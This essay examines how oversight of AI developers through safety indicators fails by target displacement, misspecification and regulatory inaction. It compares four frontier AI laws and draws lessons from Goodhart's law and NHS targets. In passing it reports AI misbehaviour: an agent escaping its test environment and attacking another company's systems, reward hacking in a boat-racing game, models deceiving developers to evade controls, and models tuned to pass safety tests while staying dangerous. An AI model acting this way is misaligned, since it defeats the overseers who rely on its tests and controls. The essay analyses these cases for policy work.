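# How Oversight of AI Developers by Safety Indicators Can Fail: Displaced Targets and Unheeded Warnings

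## What does it mean to oversee AI developers by indicators?

Governments, auditors and outside evaluators oversee AI developers to keep the companies that build powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. They rely mostly on indicators, which are measurable quantities or checkable facts used to judge safety. Examples include the computing power used to train a model, the model's score on a test, whether a company has published a safety plan, and the number of accidents it has reported. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had each enacted a law on the most advanced general-purpose models, and officials in all four places depend on such indicators to apply these laws.

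Regulators of hospitals, banks, aircraft and car exhausts have relied on this kind of oversight for decades, and it has repeatedly failed in two ways. One is target displacement, where people start working to improve the indicator instead of safety. The other is regulatory inaction, where a regulator has a good warning and the power to act on it but does not act in time. A better test may fix target displacement, but it will do little about regulatory inaction because the regulator already had the warning.

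### Why overseers do not simply measure the harm

An inspector can judge a sawmill's safety by counting injuries, but that method does not work for the harms that AI legislators have in mind. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms that legislators in New York and Illinois later copied. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An overseer who waited to count such incidents would have almost no data, and would get the first of it only after a catastrophe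 had happened.

The harm may also come late. EU legislators acknowledged in *Recital 111* of the AI Act that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Much of what matters also happens inside the company, where staff use models that nobody outside can examine. That is presumably why SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

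When oversight relies on rules, somebody also has to be able to tell whether a company has obeyed them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the act covers. The department must consider whether a developer can know in advance that the act will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether an outsider can verify it. These are all reasons to prefer a number, but they don't make the number a good guide to danger. The department has to address that separately, by keeping the definitions up to date with the technology. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that criticizes this style of oversight, still treats the wish for definite thresholds and clear verdicts as understandable.

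Most indicators in AI oversight are proxies, meaning that they stand in for something nobody can measure directly. The clearest example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU legislators described it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and they treated high capabilities as the source of systemic risk, which is roughly serious harm on the scale of the EU market or of society as a whole. Compute is thus two steps removed from the harm. Even a plain fact, such as whether a company filed a report on time, becomes a proxy when an official takes it as evidence that the company is careful.

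### Three uses of an indicator

Legislators have used training compute to decide which developers a law covers. They want to reach frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as each law defines them. In the three American states, that means a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That figure is a threshold, meaning a value of an indicator at which a legal duty or a promised action begins. The heavier duties fall only on a "large" frontier developer, one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide to put a model below that threshold in the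 same class.

Judging whether a model is safe enough is harder, and none of the four laws sets a score that a model must reach. In the states, the developer supplies the standard. It publishes a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic. It evaluates each model against those thresholds, applies safeguards where the results call for them, reviews the results and safeguards before release, and publishes a summary of the results. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would require developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it prescribed no particular standard for what they disclose. The state can penalise a large developer for departing from its own framework, so a developer that commits to little in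 its framework has few commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

Incident reports tell an overseer what has already gone wrong. They sound like the most direct indicator of the lot, since they concern events and not predictions. But the states' definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and three of its four branches require that harm has already happened:

- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
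- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

The remaining branch is broader. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an AI agent that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might never appear in the count.

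The temptation for developers depends on how an indicator is used. A developer close to a compute threshold benefits from staying under it, and one with a finished model benefits from passing its own tests. A report of zero incidents is reassuring, but both careful and secretive companies can report zero.

### What the four laws require

The three state acts share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template, and the official texts confirm this. California's governor signed the first of them, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,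 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The framework duties in New York and California cover the same list of items, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. Their wording differs, however. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. Illinois differs more, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

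In the EU, the main duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The later clauses, in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, cover cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, and let a provider use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Most of the relevant companies have signed that code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's principal rules on high-risk systems but did not change these duties or their enforcement date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase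 Begins* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or by Commission decision |
| Main duties | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
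| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for filing failures | Attorney General; the agency for filing failures | European Commission, through its AI Office |
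| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

In December 2026, only California's Attorney General and the European Commission can enforce the developers' duties listed in the table. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Commission can impose fines, and under Article 93 of the EU AI Act it can also request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

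### How the two failures differ

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge about pathogens. A week before launch, a new model scores slightly too high. The team finds that posing the questions differently brings the score under the threshold, and reports that score, though the model is as dangerous as before. This is an example of gaming, which means improving a reported indicator without making the improvement it is supposed to show, or by making something unmeasured worse. Issues in Science and Technology recounts how Volkswagen's engineers gamed emissions tests of diesel cars by writing software that detected a test and altered the car's performance while the test lasted.

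Target displacement occurs when meeting the indicator replaces reducing the harm as the working goal of the developer, the auditor or the regulator. Gaming is its crude form, but displacement can also happen without anyone cheating. A safety team may spend its whole year on the hazards the framework tests for and no time on the others. An auditor may check that a document exists without asking whether anyone follows it. These people can sincerely believe they are working on safety, which is part of why the displacement is hard for them to notice.

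An indicator can be bad even if nobody's goal has shifted, though. If engineers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold will no longer pick out the models it was meant to cover, even though everyone's aims stay the same. This is misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule's proxy does not serve the rule's purpose, or no longer does, whether or not anyone games it.

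Regulatory inaction is the failure of a body with relevant powers to use them in time on a warning it has received. Unlike target displacement, which gives the overseer a wrong picture, it happens even though the overseer's picture is good enough. A warning sign is information available before a harm that raises the probability of that harm enough to justify inquiry or action. It is fair to judge a regulator by what it knew at the time, because after a disaster nearly any file will contain something that looks like a warning. A regulator that investigates a warning and reasonably finds it baseless has not failed to act, even if its decision turns out badly.

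Inaction can include years of letters, meetings and recorded concern if officials never escalate, which means moving from noting a problem to requiring the company to fix it, with penalties if it does not. The European Commission explains that the EU's AI Office treats what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This order is sensible, but it also makes inaction hard to spot, because a dialogue that is making no progress looks much the same from outside as a productive one.

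The failures can be roughly told apart by what the regulator had on file the day before the harm. Passed tests and complete paperwork suggest target displacement or misspecification, while a memo describing the problem suggests inaction.

A good score gives a regulator a reason not to act on a warning. An official may receive a complaint from a developer's employee that the company's tests miss a dangerous behaviour, while the published results are all well within the company's limits. To act, the official has to persuade a superior and perhaps a judge, and the developer will base its defence on those results. The law can give the score even more weight. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it has no ground for the request if the model wrongly passes. In the states, the Attorney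 General has little to sue over if a developer has filed its documents, followed its framework and made no materially false statements. Scores also affect which companies regulators examine first. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that exercises the EU powers at 36 people, and a staff of that size will reasonably start with the companies that have the worst scores.

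A lack of legal power is a separate problem. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EU's most advanced AI providers had duties that nobody could enforce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with them informally but could not compel them to do anything. Shortly before that period ended, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If the AI Office made no demands of OpenAI that week, the fault lay with the timetable that legislators had chosen. The Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, so the timetable would no longer explain a failure to make demands.

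Oversight bodies are also rarely completely powerless. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct before the RAISE Act takes effect. According to Mondaq, the powers her office cites in the meantime are a state data-security statute, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a general civil authority. So deciding whether a body had relevant powers requires checking all the laws it could have used.

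The offices that receive incident reports have different duties and powers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports but cannot sue, and SB 53 allows but does not require it to pass them to other state agencies. New York's new office must at least consider forwarding them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, developers report directly to the Attorney General, so the office that receives the reports can also sue. All three acts exempt the reports from public-records law, so outsiders will depend largely on annual summaries without company names to learn whether a warning led to action. California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

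## Why does a measure stop tracking safety once it becomes the target?

Overseers usually choose an indicator because it has tracked the harm in the past. If careful companies have tended to score well on a safety test, a regulator may start to require good scores. But the requirement gives companies a reason to behave differently than they did when the regulator gathered its evidence, and good scores may then no longer indicate care. By the mid-1970s a sociologist, a psychologist and an economist had each described a version of this problem. Later writers often merge the three versions, although the claims differ.

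### Merton, Campbell and Goodhart

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) wrote about bureaucratic rules rather than numerical measures. A large bureaucracy works only if its staff behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. It instils more devotion to the rules than the work strictly needs, as an engineer builds a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Merton argued that staff then transfer their devotion from the organisation's purpose to the rules themselves. Through this displacement of goals, a rule that began as a means becomes an end, and officials go on applying it in cases that its drafters never imagined.

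Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence, but he had spent part of that time with Byrd's expedition at Little America, an Antarctic base. The naturalization bureau decided that it could not treat the base as American soil, so Balchen had broken his residence and could not get his citizenship papers. Nobody cheated or gained anything, and the same may be true when an auditor checks only that a safety plan exists.

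*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell's warning that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell illustrated both effects with American police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve. Some departments corrupted the statistic by failing to record complaints. Elsewhere, the pressure distorted criminal justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

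Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had the most stable relationship with national income. Many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and the breakdown was generally worst for the measure the central bank had chosen, according to Charles Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney in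 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to use it to control something.

In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls his part in one of the failures. In 1970 he estimated a stable relationship for Britain, which the Bank then used to argue for removing its direct controls on lending. Once the controls were gone, banks competed by offering very high interest on large deposits, and some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing borrowed money. The broad money supply shot up, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart thinks the new competition explains much of what happened, though critics blamed loose monetary policy. If he is right, the Bank helped break the relationship by using it to justify removing the controls.

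Goodhart described his law as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He added in the encyclopedia entry that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may willingly contribute to the failure by changing their own behaviour or tolerating manipulation by the people they regulate. Most retellings leave this point out.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her claim is much stronger than what Goodhart observed. He saw some relationships collapse while others, including the one for a narrower measure of British money, held up well over the same years.

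### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms that people call Goodhart's law. In their basic set-up, an overseer cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M, and accepts every case in which M reaches a cut-off. A regulator that allowed the release of any AI model with a passing score would be an example.

The simplest mechanism requires only an imperfect test. Suppose a model's score equals its true safety plus random error. The highest scorers will include some models that are very safe and some that were lucky, so as a group they will be less safe than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. The size of the gap between score and safety depends on the error. If safety and error follow independent bell curves, and safety has twice the standard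 deviation of the error, a model that scores 10 points above average will typically be 8 points safer than average. A developer can widen the gap without falsifying any result by running the test twenty times and submitting the best run.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes an indicator outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than they were built for. Counts of safety incidents may behave similarly. Among companies that log their problems diligently, a lower count probably indicates safer systems. Near zero, the relationship may reverse, because the easiest way to record no incidents is not to look for any. A regulator that gave the lightest supervision to the companies with the lowest counts could end up favouring some of the worst.

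In causal Goodhart, the overseer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and safety. Suppose that while safety plans were voluntary, mostly careful developers published them, so a published plan was good evidence of care. If a law then requires every large developer to publish one, careless companies will have plans too, and a plan will no longer be evidence of care. The law may still do good, since it gives the state promises to enforce.

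Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the overseer's. A developer that finds out which questions an evaluator asks can train its model to refuse those questions while leaving it willing to answer similar ones. Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law most closely to this kind of behaviour. They distinguish it from "cobra effects", in which the overseer's reward creates the conflict. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a regulator that gave companies credit for every security flaw they fixed might encourage them to produce software with more flaws.

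An indicator that works well on historical data may still fail against someone trying to evade it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. The public inquiry into his crimes recommended a statistical method that, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, think he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below the alarm level if he had known it. He had seemed able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was suspected. The old records were informative partly because he did not expect anyone to use them this way.

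The right fix depends on the mechanism, because a more accurate test will reduce regressional Goodhart but won't solve the problem of a company having seen the questions.

Optimizing an indicator can still improve the underlying goal, depending on how the two differ. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treated a metric as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy, and studied what happens to the goal as selection on the metric becomes more extreme. In one case, both parts followed bell curves and the goal varied more than the discrepancy. The correlation between metric and goal shrank towards zero among the selected cases, but the average value of the goal kept rising in proportion to the cut-off, an outcome they call benign. In another case, they gave the discrepancy a heavy tail, which makes very large discrepancies much more common than under a bell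 curve, and linked large discrepancies to low values of the goal. Selecting the highest scores then drove the goal towards its minimum.

A test's typical error is a poor guide to how far an overseer can push the test, because what matters is how wrong it can be at its worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that people in real settings can observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. Their model also has no adversaries, so the benign result gives no reassurance where a developer is actively working to raise its score.

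### Dials and tin openers

Bevan and Hood examined the targets that the British government set for English hospitals and ambulance services in the early 2000s. The targets brought dramatic improvements in reported performance, along with evidence of gaming. Bevan and Hood's framework applies to any overseer that publishes targets and attaches rewards or penalties to them.

In 1995, Carter and colleagues distinguished between "dials" and "tin openers". A dial gives a reading that an overseer can act on. Tin openers "do not give answers but prompt investigation and inquiry", and most indicators are tin openers. The date a developer filed an incident report is a dial, but only for whether the report was on time. A model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is a tin opener, because a high score might reflect textbook facts that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and a low one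 might reflect badly written questions. An official who gets a surprising score should therefore look into it before doing anything else.

Some matters have neither direct measures ("dials") nor indicators that prompt further investigation ("tin openers"). For example, an outside regulator may have no usable data on what a company's staff do with an unreleased model. Other matters are left out of the targets because the people who wrote them gave those matters a lower priority. Anyone who governs by targets has to assume that none of these gaps matters much, and that the dials, perhaps with the tin openers added, are a good enough basis for rewards and penalties. That is a large assumption even if everyone is honest. Bevan and Hood call it synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

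For what happens when people are less than honest, Bevan and Hood turn to the Soviet Union, which ran its factories on production targets for about 60 years. They describe three effects:

- The ratchet effect arises when planners base next year's target on this year's results. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then avoid doing too well. An economist wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An AI developer might hold back in the same way if a regulator turned each year's best safeguard results into the next year's minimum.
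- The threshold effect arises when everybody faces the same target. Those below it have to improve, but those above it have a reason to slip back. If a rule required safeguards to block 95% of attacks, a developer that blocked 99% could save money by getting worse.
- Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. Soviet factories notoriously neglected quality. A developer might take staff off the monitoring of its internal systems to prepare for a published test.

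A planner can't easily fix both the ratchet and threshold effects. Separate targets based on past performance reduce crowding around a common threshold but strengthen the ratchet effect, while a single target for everyone weakens the ratchet effect but increases crowding.

The amount of gaming also depends on organisations' motives, which Bevan and Hood sort into four types. "Saints" report their own failures without being asked. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the overseer's goals but will game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to conceal their conduct. Targets can work tolerably well if saints and honest triers form a large majority and the targets do not change that. Bevan and Hood doubt that the majority will last, because honest organisations notice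 when gamers collect the rewards. An AI developer that publishes a worrying test result while its competitors publish clean ones may well disclose less next time.

An overseer who does not know the mix of types cannot tell what a good result means. Suppose a developer reports that its new model has passed a test for dangerous knowledge. Bevan and Hood's framework allows for four situations:

- All is well, both in what the test covers and in everything else the company does.
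- The model is safe in the respect tested, but the company achieved this by neglecting something unmeasured, such as protecting the model from thieves.
- The model passes without being safe even in that respect. It refuses the exact questions in the test and answers the same questions in different words.
- The model failed, and the company hid the failure by leaving out results or inventing them.

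The regulator receives the same report in each case, so it would have to look at something other than the score to find out which case it was in.

### How a reward for one task affects another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how ordinary incentives can produce output distortion without anyone having bad character. In the model, a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several kinds of work. The principal cannot see how much effort the agent puts into each, but sees some noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on the signals. The agent chooses a list of efforts, t, to maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t), where μ(t) is the expected value of the signals, α is the bonus rate on each signal, and C(t) is the agent's cost of effort.

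Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where this cost depends only on total effort. In that case, a higher bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. So a bonus both motivates people to work and directs what they work on.

Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The opponents could be right. In the model, a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of some of the work exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses, though this presumably depends on workers being willing to do a decent job without a bonus. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the bonus on the measurable one should be. An employer can also restrict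 competing activities, or give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to an AI developer. The developer has 10 units of effort to divide between measured safety work, a, and unmeasured safety work, b. Safety is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either kind of work helps less than the one before. The regulator sees only the indicator, √a.

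If the developer cares only about safety, it divides its effort equally, 5 and 5, because at that point a little more of either kind of work would add the same amount of safety. Safety is then 2√5, or 4.47, and the indicator is 2.24.

Now the regulator also gives the developer a reward equal to twice the indicator. The developer maximises √a + √b + 2√a = 3√a + √b. At the best split, it gains nothing by moving a little effort from one kind of work to the other, so 3/(2√a) must equal 1/(2√b). This makes a nine times b, so the developer picks a = 9 and b = 1. The indicator rises by about a third, to 3.00, while safety falls by about a tenth, to 4.00, so a regulator that looked only at the indicator would think the policy had worked.

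But the reward may also persuade the developer to put more effort into safety overall. If total effort rises to 12.5 units, with nine-tenths still going to measured work, safety returns to 4.47. Any further effort makes the developer safer than it was before the regulator stepped in.

| Illustration | Measured work (a) | Unmeasured work (b) | Safety | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cares only about safety | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
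| Added reward of half the indicator | 6.92 | 3.08 | 4.39 | 2.63 |
| Added reward of twice the indicator | 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Added reward of twice the indicator, total effort 12.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 4.47 | 3.35 |

The distortion still lowers safety in the last row, since an equal split of 12.5 units would have given a safety of 5.00. A weaker reward does much less damage. When the reward is half the indicator, safety falls by only 2%, and the developer could make up for it by raising its total effort to about 10.4 units.

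Whether a target helps therefore depends on how much unmeasured work the developer would have done anyway and how much extra effort the target produces, which theory alone cannot settle. The risk is small at a company that was doing almost no safety work and grows with the amount it was doing voluntarily. The illustration also assumes that measured work only takes effort away from unmeasured work. The loss will be smaller if staff who prepare for the regulator's test learn things that help with the unmeasured work.

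### Rules that fail without any gaming

An indicator can also become useless when nobody has tried to influence it. The law article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its central concept, misspecification, from AI research. AI researchers distinguish between what a designer wants from a system, the objective the designer writes down, and what the system ends up doing. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by completing the course. The agent learned to score more by driving in tight circles to collect bonuses, even though it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire.

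A legal rule similarly has a purpose, a text, and effects that depend on how officials and courts apply the text. The article explains the two main forms of misspecification with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it bans many vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to keep out loud music, the rule is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in on foot.

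Some mismatch between a measure and its goal is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. Occasional errors are therefore a weak objection to a threshold, though the objection becomes serious when errors are so common or so harmful that the rule no longer serves its purpose.

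New technology can quickly cause this. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home recording, expecting that digital tape recorders would soon be in every home. The law made royalties part of the price of digital recording devices, but its definitions left out music stored on computer hard drives. Consumers copied music with computers instead. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device, though it recognised that this would leave the law with little effect. In less than six years, the law had come to leave out far too much of the copying it was meant to cover.

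Nevada's legislators made the opposite mistake in 2011, when they defined driverless cars so broadly that their law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. They had to repeal the law and replace it.

A numerical threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. American limits on supercomputer exports lost their value as ordinary computers became faster, and the article predicts the same problem for thresholds on AI training compute. As computing power gets cheaper, more models will exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable, while better training methods will let powerful models stay below it.

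Misspecification can also make gaming possible. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they had technically never been in orbit. They could approach the United States while evading its early-warning system. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that explicitly named such missiles.

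Officials may be slow to correct a misspecified rule, for the reason Merton gave. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers openly identify proxies as such, so that decision-makers are less likely to treat regulating them as an end in itself. Balchen's case combined the two problems. The residence requirement was presumably a proxy for attachment to the United States, and a poor one for a man who had left the country on an American expedition. The officials held too closely to its wording to consider its purpose.

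## What happened when public bodies were governed by targets?

England's National Health Service (NHS) is the best-documented case of government by targets. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each NHS organisation an annual rating of up to three stars, which reduced about 50 kinds of targets to one published score. Managers with poor scores faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. By the mid-2000s the regime covered about 600 organisations. Bevan and Hood called it "targets and terror", and developed their account of gaming to judge whether the regime had succeeded.

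### What the star ratings appeared to achieve

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, also found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Ambulance services improved just as sharply. Since 1996 their target had been to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services still managed only 40%. In 2002–03 this became a key target in the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the penalties probably explain much of the improvement, though NHS funding was also rising fast.

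Waits for planned hospital admissions fell too. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting longer than 12 months. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

Wales is a useful comparison because, according to *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), it had similar policies, hospital structures and resources to England's before 2001, and afterwards the two differed mainly in how they treated hospitals that failed. By 2002 waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, the London School of Economics' summary of Bevan's research. Scotland later began to hold hospitals to account for their targets too, and then caught up with England.

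These comparisons are good evidence that sanctions changed the reported figures, but weaker evidence about what happened to patients, because much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and English managers had far more to lose from reporting poor figures than Welsh managers did.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed by the regulator said they had. Some of this gap may be due to honest error, since patients can misjudge how long they waited, and the National Audit Office found that hospitals recorded the times poorly, on computer systems that mostly predated the target. The survey is also evidence that waits had shortened, since only 69% of patients had reported leaving within four hours two years earlier. By patients' accounts, though, the service was still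 much further from its target than the official figure implied.

The ambulance figures look worse. If staff record response times honestly, the number of calls should tail off fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and then a sudden drop. This strongly suggests that somebody had changed times just over the eight-minute limit to times just under it. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence of "corrected" times in a third of ambulance services.

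Services also had a lot of freedom to decide what to count. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in the life-threatening category and others more than 50%, and it was unclear when the eight-minute clock should start. The category rules meant that some patients in urgent need had to wait behind less serious cases that had been classed as life-threatening. There were strong allegations that some services met the target by moving ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.

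Doctors in emergency departments reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for each emergency admission within 12 hours. One response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds.

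The best-known case of harm came from the Bristol Eye Hospital, which had a target for how soon it saw new patients but none for follow-up appointments. Managers met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 people lost some or all of their sight, according to a parliamentary committee's findings reported in Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003). The number came from clinical incident forms covering two years, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. Newspapers, however, overstated it, so reports of gaming need checking as much as reports of success do. The committee's chair told Parliament that the count grew from tens to hundreds as the story spread, and that The Sun put it in the thousands (Hansard, 2004).

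Nobody knows how common any of this was, because no one systematically audited the data. The checks that did take place were partial:

- The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records, and in five of the trusts they came to light only after outsiders applied pressure.
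- The Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

From studies like these, Bevan and Hood estimated that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed a target. The low figure comes from the Audit Commission's count of three trusts out of 41, and the high one from the third of ambulance services with corrected times. The two studies looked at different targets in different ways, so a midpoint would not be a sound estimate of the true rate.

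The lack of an audit may have been deliberate. Ministers had promised shorter waits and wanted to announce them, so they had little reason to look for evidence that the numbers were wrong. Similarly, Soviet supervisors were judged by the same production figures as the factories they oversaw, and they often knowingly allowed gaming or encouraged it.

The star ratings were also a poor guide to the quality of treatment. A study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's rating and how well its patients did. A clinical service could be scandalously bad in a three-star trust or excellent in a trust with no stars.

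### A crude target that saved lives

The star ratings ended in the mid-2000s, but the four-hour target remained. From December 2004 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in November 2010 the government relaxed this to 95%. By 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for every patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

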